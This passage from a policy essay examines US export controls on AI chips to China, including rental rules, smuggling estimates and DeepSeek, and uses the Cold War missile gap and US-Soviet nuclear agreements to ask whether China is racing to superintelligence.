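Chinese companies had meanwhile found a way to use the best chips without importing them. In October 2023 the bureau barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it did not expressly mention renting. Companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand could therefore buy the chips, install them in local data centres and sell computing time to Chinese customers over the internet. All four countries became leading importers of AI chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. When Commerce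 issued guidance on chips in mid-2026, Beijing protested, but lawyers considered it more a clarification than a new restriction. The overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies already could not buy advanced chips freely, according to Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

The rule that Commerce filed on 16 November deals directly with renting. Its stated purpose is to stop companies from China and other embargoed countries from using American chips "to train advanced SI models" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to such companies. That equals about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict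 China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, or about 760 of the older H100s. The limit is low, since developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips or more.

An operator can't avoid the rule by dividing the chips among several sites, because the bureau counts data centres that share work over a network as one. Morrison Foerster points out that the rule also applies when an operator buys chips for other customers and later rents them to Chinese ones. Operators that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence.

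Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because Commerce considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The rule also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. That exemption may be hard to police, because Alibaba and ByteDance rent chips in Malaysia and both run such systems and build advanced AI models.

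The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. The bureau previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. It had also urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, which suggests it thought it needed new powers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The House passed the bill in January 2026. The bureau now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, so companies that thought they were complying may have been violating the rules for three years.

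Operators seem to be taking the rule seriously so far. A day after it took effect, the Malaysian arm of the Dubai company Damac gave up its deposit on a $49 million land purchase, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Mint also reports that data-centre operators with Chinese clients expect licences to be hard to get and are looking for American customers. Some people in the industry predict that smaller operators will instead smuggle their chips into China.

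### How much compute China has

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) offers the most careful public estimate of chip smuggling. It measures smuggled chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch AI gives a median estimate of 660,000 for the true total, with a 90 percent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

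These figures also give a rough idea of China's total compute. The documented 300,000 equal about a quarter of what China acquired legally or made itself, so those two sources supplied about 1.2 million. Adding the median estimate for smuggling brings the total to nearly 1.9 million, of which a little over a third was smuggled.

For comparison, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates American production in 2026 at 6.89 million B300-equivalents. The B300 is a newer Nvidia chip with more than twice the computing power of an H100. One year's American output would therefore be at least seven times all the compute China had accumulated by the end of 2025. American companies sell chips worldwide, so some of this compute will be outside the United States, but hardly any of it is meant for China.

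Chinese factories produce far less. The same think tank expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, about 1 to 2 percent of the American total. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who cites these figures in arguing for controls, adds that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful in 2027. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's alone. Without foreign memory chips, that share could fall to about 1 percent by 2028.

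With so few chips of its own, China depends heavily on channels that the controls were supposed to close. The Institute for Progress estimates that China gets about 24 percent of its AI compute by renting abroad and 22 percent from smuggled chips, according to Mint. If the November rule ended all the renting, Chinese companies would keep 76 percent of their compute. If their total would otherwise double every year, the loss would set them back about five months. That is substantial for companies that are perhaps half a year behind, but they could still compete, and more smuggling could make up part of the loss.

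Inspectors have struggled to stop the smuggling. In December 2025 an American officer visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check on a company's Nvidia servers. According to an indictment, the company showed the officer dummy machines with stickers peeled from the real ones. The indictment alleges that the company diverted at least $510 million worth of servers to China. Only eight of these officers worked abroad in 2025. The government expects to have 20 by the end of 2026, and perhaps 65 a year later if Congress pays for them.

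Other evidence of smuggling is less direct. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling, though countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists Chinese institutions that have sought restricted chips through public tenders, including a state research institute that awarded a contract for four A100s and evidently saw no need to hide the purchase. The quantities are tiny, and A100s may have entered China before October 2022.

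All these estimates are uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes its total as accurate only to within a factor of ten, because outsiders don't know how much compute Chinese companies rent or smuggle. Those two sources may supply nearly half of China's compute, so the American government has no reliable measure of what its most important AI policy has achieved.

### DeepSeek and distillation

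In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public system on many reasoning tests. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Many commentators concluded that export controls had failed, or had even forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient.

DeepSeek reported that it had trained the underlying model, V3, on 2,048 H800 chips for about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. The figure amazed investors, but it covered only the final training run and left out earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of buying the chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rule, and it was legal to sell in China until October 2023. DeepSeek's success therefore shows that the rule's threshold was badly drawn more than it shows that a ban on powerful chips failed. The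 company's founder had said that its main problem was the shortage of advanced chips, not money.

Compute still matters when training becomes more efficient. If a new method gives the same result with half the chips, a company with ten times as many chips can use it too and train a much stronger model. Efficiency helps China more in deploying AI than in training it. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that good open-weight models reduce the compute a factory needs to deploy AI, and that Chinese manufacturers then collect industrial data that American companies lack. Controls on training chips may not prevent that advantage. The Commission also proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, but the competition described in this paper doesn't involve AGI.

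American officials also accuse Chinese developers of copying American models by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Without access to the stronger model's parameters, a developer can still reproduce behaviour that took far more compute to create. *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says* (Pearson, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the House Select Committee on China accused Chinese companies of extracting American capabilities through "industrial-scale fraud". The White House made a similar charge that month.

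Nobody has publicly shown how much of China's progress is due to distillation. If the effect is large, it weakens the case for chip controls, because each advance by an American company also helps its rivals. American companies can limit distillation by checking their customers' identities and blocking suspicious accounts. Chip rules can do little to stop it, although a company that distils a model still needs chips to train its copy and serve its users. The old diffusion rule would not have helped much, because it covered the export of model parameters rather than the answers models give. The November rule removed that control.

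### Whether the controls help Chinese chipmakers

Critics fear the controls will strengthen China's own chip industry. If Nvidia can't sell there, Huawei gains a large protected market, and Chinese AI companies have a reason to put up with Huawei's worse chips and help improve them. Kyle Chan described an aggressive Chinese drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors when he testified to the House committee in April 2026. If that drive succeeds, Nvidia will have lost its Chinese customers, and Washington will have lost its influence over China's supply of compute.

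Defenders answer that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before 2022 and would pursue it whatever Nvidia was allowed to sell. The controls may have added urgency, and they did give Chinese companies a commercial reason to join in. But although Huawei has customers and money, its output is still no more than a few percent of Nvidia's because it cannot easily buy the memory and chipmaking tools it needs. This makes the controls on those inputs more valuable in the long run than the limits on finished chips. Lithography machines are also harder to smuggle and keep running than processors, because each one is the size of a bus and needs constant servicing.

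Even these controls have gaps. The House Select Committee on China found that Chinese factories keep restricted tools running after the sale, and that Chinese designers use shell companies to get around checks at foreign chip manufacturers. It wants Congress to pass several bills in response.

How much the critics' point matters depends partly on when powerful AI arrives. If AGI is two or three years away, keeping China short of chips until 2030 could affect who builds it first, even if it also makes Huawei stronger by 2035. If AGI is decades away, or never gives anyone decisive power, the United States is giving up a large export market for a delay that won't matter in the long run. People who expect AGI soon, and think it will give decisive power to whoever builds it first, therefore have the most reason to support the controls.

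### Whether selling chips fits a race

Supporters of selling chips to China argue that companies that build on Nvidia's hardware and software depend on an American supplier, and that the sales take customers Huawei needs and earn Nvidia money for research. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, did much to promote this argument (*US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*, The Business Times).

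This plan is reasonable for a contest over markets, in which the biggest seller does best, but it makes little sense in a race to AGI, where the leader's advantage is compute. Taking 25 percent of the price does not reduce what a Chinese laboratory can do with an H200. An administration that calls AI a race it must win and still sells chips to China must either mean a commercial race or believe that the sales are too small to matter.

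The H200 decision received more attention than its effects justify, if exports really were minimal. The administration gave up far more by dropping the diffusion rule without a replacement. Reuters found that for eighteen months, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. Rented chips came to provide about a quarter of China's compute.

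The officials involved disagreed on strategy. In an unusual announcement, Commerce said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed its release. Treasury Secretary Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation since 2024 for possible export violations, but that Commerce had not. Megaspeed says it obeys the law. Trump said one side in the dispute "wants to be friendly with China" and the other wants "a blowup", and called both views acceptable.

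A scandal also affected the rule's timing. Huang had resigned days earlier over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, though he returned to Nvidia after eleven days. Rush Doshi, who handled China policy on Biden's National Security Council, thought the controversy had driven the rule. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, the Chinese academic Chen Hong likewise blamed domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles". If they are right, Beijing has little reason to see the rule as part of a settled plan or to expect it to last.

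### Whether controls and cooperation can coexist

Critics also warn that Beijing will not work on shared dangers with a government trying to hold back China's industry. The Chinese Foreign Ministry called the November rule "economic coercion", said it went against the two sides' common understandings, and promised "necessary measures". Yet Xi met Trump two days later as planned, and the pledge on military decisions and the promise of joint guardrails followed. Beijing evidently did not consider the rule a reason to stop talking. This is only modest evidence against the critics' warning, because neither government had yet decided on a single licence and both leaders had other business to settle, including trade.

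Some defenders think that controls make cooperation more likely because Washington can offer to relax them. Events in autumn 2025 partly support this view. The Commerce Department extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it, and China responded with sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year. The US controls worked as a bargaining tool, but so did China's, and Washington got no concession on AI safety in return.

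Using the controls for bargaining also conflicts with the main reason for having them. Washington can offer to lift a restriction in exchange for a safety agreement only if it is willing to let China have the chips, which it would not be if it considered them too dangerous for China to have under any circumstances. American officials could resolve this by keeping the limits on chipmaking tools and offering a fixed number of finished chips, which they could withhold later if China broke the agreement, but they have not announced such an offer.

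The controls' effect on cooperation also depends on what the two governments want to agree about. Chip controls matter most for a cap on the compute used to train models, because each side would have to know how many chips the other has. Licences and inspections help Washington know where many advanced chips are, but the controls also give Chinese companies a reason to obtain chips secretly. Before the two governments could verify a cap, Beijing would have to declare several hundred thousand chips that American law bars from China, and Washington would have to decide whether to let China keep them.

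## The missile gap, and whether China is racing to superintelligence

Washington cannot reliably count China's chips, and it knows even less about what Chinese leaders want to do with them. American officials faced a similar problem in the late 1950s. They expected the Soviet Union to build hundreds of long-range missiles before the United States could match them, and Democrats attacked President Dwight Eisenhower for letting this "missile gap" open. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States had more missiles than the Soviet Union. Critics of the AI race conclude from this that a country can start racing because of a false belief about its rival.

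### How analysts came to expect 500 missiles

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another, and in the 1950s nobody could stop one in flight. The Soviet Union announced its first successful test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In November the American intelligence agencies predicted, in a joint forecast known as a National Intelligence Estimate, that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it ran a crash programme. The United States planned to have only 65 Atlas ICBMs by 1961, according to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of histories and declassified documents.

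The number 500 came from an earlier mistake about bombers, as the journalist Fred Kaplan explains in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint. In July 1955 American attachés counted 28 Soviet Bison bombers flying over Moscow. Air Force analysts assumed about twice as many existed. They estimated how many the Moscow factory could build with two shifts, assumed the Soviets would open a second factory, and forecast about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. They also believed the Soviets wanted to attack a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers, and this match seemed to confirm the forecast.

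Economists at the CIA found the flaw in the Air Force's forecast by studying the numbers on the bombers' tails. The numbers observed ran from 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, with none in between. The factory was evidently building bombers in batches of five, not the ten the Air Force had assumed, so the forecast was about double what it should have been. The argument over bombers ended when Sputnik was launched. The Air Force dropped its forecast of 500 bombers and, Kaplan writes, predicted 500 missiles instead.

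Evidence against the new forecast soon appeared. By the summer of 1958 the Soviet Union had tested only six ICBMs, although American manufacturers thought a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it. The CIA kept its forecast for the time being because it did not know how long a lull in testing had to last before it meant anything. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact in a paper that June.

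### Who gained from the forecast

The Air Force had the most to gain, since a large Soviet missile force was its main argument for building thousands of missiles of its own. Rumours spread among its officers that the CIA was hiding evidence of further Soviet tests. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for Convair, which made the Atlas missile, passed the rumours to Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat preparing to run for president in 1960. In August 1958 the two men took the story to Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, who had a committee investigate. The committee found nothing to support Lanphier and suggested that his sources had included tests of shorter-range missiles in their count.

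Eisenhower was less worried than his critics because he had asked an aide to find out what had happened to the bomber gap. He could not explain why publicly, since much of his evidence came from secret U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union. Even analysts at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, received forecasts only from the Air Force. To be cautious, they checked whether their conclusions would hold if the Soviets attacked with 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500, unaware that some agencies expected 50.

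Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, explained the lack of evidence by claiming that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and medieval monasteries. By that reasoning, even photographs that showed no missiles were evidence of Soviet cunning. Kuiken's advice to assume that China could surprise the United States at any time is more reasonable, but a lack of evidence cannot count against it either.

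People with something to gain from an estimate were sometimes right. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they benefited from low estimates of Soviet missiles. In early 1960 they predicted that the Soviet Union would have only 50 by the middle of 1961. Few people in the CIA or the Air Force took this forecast seriously, partly because the motive was so obvious, but it was the closest to the truth.

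### What the satellites showed

U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union when Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960, ending the flights. That August, US intelligence agencies could not agree on a forecast of Soviet missile numbers, so they printed three. For mid-1963, the Army and Navy expected 200 missiles, the CIA 400 and the Air Force 700. According to the *National Intelligence Estimate*, reproduced by the US State Department, the Air Force's figures meant that by mid-1961 the Soviets could be confident of severely damaging most American bomber bases in one salvo. On the CIA's figures, they would reach that point a few months later. On the Army and Navy's figures, the Soviets could destroy American cities in 1961 but posed no such threat to the bases.

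Later that month a satellite in the secret Corona programme returned its first film, which covered more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The early pictures were blurry, but they improved over the following year and showed that many suspected launch sites were either something else or barely under construction. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who was spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing and had hardly any ICBMs.

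On 21 September 1961, US intelligence agencies made "a sharp downward revision" in a classified estimate of Soviet missile strength. The US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) records that they now believed the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers that could fire at the United States. The Air Force dissented and put the number at about 50. Analysts who reviewed the whole Soviet programme later in the 1960s concluded that the true number that summer had been four.

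| Date | Joint forecast, February 1960 | Air Force forecast, February 1960 | Joint forecast, June 1961 | Joint forecast, September 1961 | Actual Soviet launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 10–25 (in September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | – | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 75–125 | 91 |

Better information made the forecasts much more accurate. The February 1960 forecast was at least 35 times the actual number for a date only 16 months away, while the September 1961 forecast was right about a date two years away.

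Meanwhile, the United States had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at the same time after Sputnik. It deployed its first ICBMs in 1959, and Bird and Bird think it was probably already ahead of the Soviet Union that year. It was also preparing Minuteman missiles in hardened shelters, and Polaris submarines that each carried 16 nuclear missiles and were almost impossible to find.

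### What the missile gap can teach

The Soviet Union then built the large force that Americans had feared. The US State Department has published a later estimate of 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964, and by October 1972 American analysts counted more than 1,500. The timing is consistent with the American build-up having caused this growth, but the Soviets had probably begun work on a better missile by about 1958, because their first one was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. The analysts who corrected the estimate in 1961 still thought that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as they could get them. They also expected the growing number of hardened American missile sites to influence Soviet plans. The false belief in a missile gap therefore probably sped up an arms race that both countries had other reasons to pursue.

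The mistake was also narrower than the phrase "missile gap" suggests. The Soviets had tested an ICBM first, and the agencies' estimate of 250 to 300 medium-range launchers, most of them within range of Europe, survived the 1961 revision. Analysts had misjudged how many ICBMs the Soviets had chosen to build. They could also underestimate Soviet weapons, as they did with the biological weapons that the Soviet Union concealed for years. The missile gap is a reason to look for evidence of what China is doing before responding, but not a basis for predicting what that evidence will show.

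### Where the idea of an AI race came from

American fears of losing an AI race to China began in 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That year China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The article draws mostly on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper about the technology industry's part in spreading the idea of a race. The article's author wrote the paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others.

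Also in 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the United States behind China. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell software and data services to the armed forces, argued for a larger military AI budget. Scale AI's chief executive told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion during this period, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million.

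Opponents of AI regulation have made the same argument. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing a California bill that would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* says that treating economic and security aims as part of one arms race is "a critical asset for US AI firms", because it wins them government support.

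But people who worried about dangerous AI also promoted the race. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where several architects of the chip controls had worked. Ideas from both research organisations influenced President Biden's officials. Many of these officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and give its owner lasting dominance, so they tried to keep China from getting it first. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

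Several of Trump's advisers reject that premise. Both administrations spoke of a race, but they meant different things by it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy there, said winning meant having the world run on American technology.

Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The lobbying record supports him on who told the story, but that doesn't settle whether the story is true, as the Army and Navy's forecast showed. Nvidia also has a motive, since it gains when officials think the contest is about market share. Evidence of a company's motives is a reason to check its claims about China against what China does.

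### The evidence that China has other priorities

China's main blueprint for AI, the AI Plus programme of 2025, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, Transformer reports. It aims to spread AI through industry and public services to strengthen the economy and help the country cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan published in March 2026 mentions general AI only as something whose "development paths" the country will explore. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which changed whole economies over decades and gave nobody a decisive advantage overnight.

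The usual Chinese term for AGI would translate more naturally as "general-purpose AI", which also suggests a tool with many uses. Chinese scientists disagree about how to build it. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that developers can build it by training ever larger language models. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, think such a system would have to act in the physical world, as a robot does. If they are right, a huge state programme to train language models would waste scarce chips.

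*China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) reports a similar account from a Chinese AI specialist at a meeting in Tokyo in December 2025. The specialist said that the largest Chinese companies were pursuing AGI, but that the idea was not driving Communist Party policy or most investment. The specialist added that hundreds of smaller companies were competing to sell products that brought in money now, especially in robotics and manufacturing. Kulacki does not name the specialist, who may have had reasons to reassure an American audience, so the account is useful background but weak evidence about the leadership's plans.

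The Chinese government's use of its chips is better evidence than what it publishes. Transformer found no concerted attempt to pool the country's compute in one place, which a state effort to build AGI would probably require. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, while Zhipu, the Chinese developer now known as Z.ai, had raised only about $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing. Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Comparing Zhipu with OpenAI exaggerates the difference, however, because Zhipu is a young company and OpenAI is the best-funded American laboratory. Alibaba pays for its AI from the profits of a huge online business, and in February 2025 it promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years.

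### The argument from diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives a reason to think AI Plus's approach could matter more than reaching AGI first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rise much more by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy than by inventing it first, and that spreading it depends on having enough ordinary engineers who can use it. Around 1900 Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading industrial power, partly because it trained large numbers of mechanical engineers who brought new machines into many industries.

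Ding's argument weakens the case for an American crash programme, but it is no reason to be relaxed about China. If spreading AI matters most, a Chinese government that ignores AGI and puts AI into its factories may be competing in the right way. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, points to some of China's advantages in doing this, including strong industry, plentiful sector-specific data and many moderately skilled engineers. But Ding has argued that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them, which would make AI Plus an attempt to correct a weakness.

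Supporters of racing can object that Ding's examples come from technologies, such as the electric motor, that could not improve themselves. In an intelligence explosion, where AI designs better AI, well-equipped factories might not help a country whose AI had fallen behind. People who doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen soon have good reason to follow Ding, but more historical evidence is unlikely to persuade those who expect one, because they think the past is a poor guide.

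### The case that China is racing, or soon will be

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate goal. These companies could reach AGI whether or not the Communist Party has made it a national aim. The government currently regards AI as a tool for industry, but it could take over the companies' work once it saw what they had. How quickly Chinese leaders could change course may matter more to American officials than what those leaders want now.

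Low spending is also a poor guide to ambition when a country can't buy what it needs. Even if China badly wanted to win, American export controls would make it look slower and more frugal than the United States. Ng suggests that betting everything on scale would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer chips and less money. That explains their current behaviour, but not what they would do with more of both. The Soviet Union had only four launchers in 1961 because it was waiting for a better missile, and China could similarly be waiting for better chips from its own factories.

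Public documents are just as hard to interpret. Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force to make other countries fear it. A government that was behind in AI, and whose rival could tighten the supply of chips, would have good reason to understate its efforts and talk about hospitals and factories instead. Although Khrushchev was bluffing, Penkovskiy told the CIA that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles because the party could direct the whole economy towards building them. China's leaders control private companies less tightly than the Soviet party controlled its economy, but much more tightly than an American president does.

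Military purchases can show that the Chinese army wants AI to guide drones, sift intelligence or plan operations, which matters to anyone who might have to fight it. Some analysts also use them to judge whether China is racing to superintelligence, but contracts for such systems would look much the same whether or not a country was racing to AGI. The United States buys similar systems, and the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, yet nobody would call that a programme to build superintelligence.

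The strongest objection to treating China as if it were racing is that American policy might cause it to race. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* already identifies a "snowball effect", in which stronger American controls lead Beijing to seek leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. In the summer of 2025, a participant at a conference in Shanghai complained that the White House's AI Action Plan had made things harder for Chinese advocates of safety rules. The plan's opening line, which declares a race for global dominance, gave their opponents an easy reply. The complaint illustrates how American policy could change China's, though it doesn't prove that this has happened.

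Chinese state media now make this argument themselves. In late September 2026, just after Trump and Xi met in Washington, Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026) warned that if each side assumes restraint will let the other get ahead, both will conclude they must speed up. American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and Chinese progress then persuades Washington to restrict more. The article ran in a state weekly under Edemilson Paraná's byline, so it is not an official statement, but Beijing has an obvious interest in discouraging American controls. Paraná writes that AI matters too much to both countries for their competition to soften, and he calls for a dialogue to keep it within bounds.

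### What evidence would tell the two views apart

To judge whether China is racing to superintelligence, an American analyst could start with how it uses its chips. If Beijing ordered Alibaba and other companies to give much of their compute to one laboratory, the order would be hard to explain as a plan to improve factories. If most of the chips kept serving customers, there would be a stronger case that China is focused on diffusion. Satellites can help find large data centres and estimate their electricity supply, but they are less useful here than Corona was for the missile gap, because a launch pad has only one purpose, while a data centre can train a frontier model one month and run shopping recommendations the next.

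Chinese regulators discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip, and they seem to have cared more about developing a domestic industry than about the next year of AI progress. A government that believed the first country to reach AGI would rule the world should want every good chip it could get, so this is evidence against a sprint to superintelligence, although it would fit a government preparing for a race in the 2030s. Eager purchases of the far more powerful H200 would be evidence for a sprint.

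Chinese developers release many of their strongest models with open weights, which gives away much of what a racing country would want to protect. If they stopped releasing their best models, published less and limited their researchers' travel, that secrecy would be another sign of a state race. Any one of these changes could have a commercial explanation, since American companies also keep their best models closed. But it would be much harder to explain all three commercially if they happened at once on government orders.

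The CIA's analysts eventually made progress by working out what a large missile programme would require and then looking for it. American contractors told them how much labour and equipment each launch site took. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile specialist, used this to calculate that 500 Soviet missiles would need up to half a million construction workers and numerous factories. Nobody could find anything on that scale. Analysts could do the same for AI by estimating the chips, electricity and staff that a Chinese crash programme would need, and deciding in advance how long to search before lowering their estimate. The CIA had no such deadline. It noticed in 1958 that the Soviets were testing too few missiles, but the agencies did not bring their estimate of Soviet strength close to the true number until September 1961.

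## Nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow

Satellites disproved the missile gap and later made treaties limiting missiles possible, because each government could count the other's missiles from space. The United States and the Soviet Union had already reached simpler agreements that needed no counting. Advocates of limited cooperation on AI often cite this record as proof that enemies can manage a shared danger while competing in everything else. The record also includes failures, and since February 2026 no treaty has limited the two countries' nuclear arsenals.

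The first proposal was also the most ambitious. In 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan to give all atomic weapons to an international authority and forbid every country to make its own. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested a bomb three years later. Later agreements required much less of both sides.

### The hotline of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long message in which Khrushchev offered a way to end the crisis. Near the end, he had his messages read on Moscow radio because diplomatic telegrams were too slow. Both governments wanted to keep such delays from starting a nuclear war.

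In June 1963 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct line, which opened that August. It carried typed text instead of speech so leaders had time to think and translators could get the words right. Each side gave the other teleprinters for its own alphabet and delivered coding tapes through its embassy. The agreement limited no weapons, so the two governments only had to check that the line worked, which operators did every hour.

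President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, Johnson told Kosygin that the American aircraft flying towards the area were going to help the crew. Soviet commanders might otherwise have concluded that the United States was joining the war. President Jimmy Carter used the hotline in 1979 to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but Soviet leaders hadn't acted on a misunderstanding, and their troops stayed for nine years.

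The hotline stayed in use after the Soviet Union collapsed. It was cheap and gave neither side a military advantage, and a government that cut it off would have lost its quickest way to explain itself to the other.

### Locks on warheads

A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops anyone from setting off a nuclear warhead without the right code. In the early 1960s, American officials worried that a rogue officer or an intruder might seize one of the warheads they kept with allied forces in Europe. President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for these weapons in June 1962. That December, John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described American safeguards in a public speech, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt its own.

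American officials explained to Moscow the principle behind the locks on American nuclear weapons but kept the designs secret, because the details could have helped a thief get round them. Washington did not ask for anything in return or seek to inspect Soviet warheads. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States gained from a safer Soviet arsenal even if Moscow never reciprocated. In 1971 the two governments signed an agreement to maintain their safeguards and to tell each other immediately about any accident that might start a nuclear war.

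The Soviet Union developed its own locks for nuclear weapons, though outsiders cannot tell how much American openness helped. The United States was slow to fit them to all its weapons. Its navy resisted, and for decades the crews of American missile submarines could physically fire their missiles without a code from outside the submarine.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

American and Soviet warships spent much of the 1960s following, blocking and threatening one another. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. Any such accident could have led a captain to open fire.

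The American and Soviet navies agreed in May 1972 to stop simulating attacks on each other's ships, to keep a safe distance while watching them, and to announce their manoeuvres with agreed signals. They also promised to give a few days' warning of exercises that might endanger shipping. Captains could see for themselves whether the other side obeyed. The navies reported violations through naval attachés, and their officers met every year to review the complaints.

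Dangerous encounters became less common, and the annual meetings continued even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The rules treated both navies alike, and the officers who discussed them had commanded ships themselves and worked mostly out of public view. But the agreement could not settle political disputes. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow objected to their being in Soviet waters at all.

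### SALT I and the ABM Treaty

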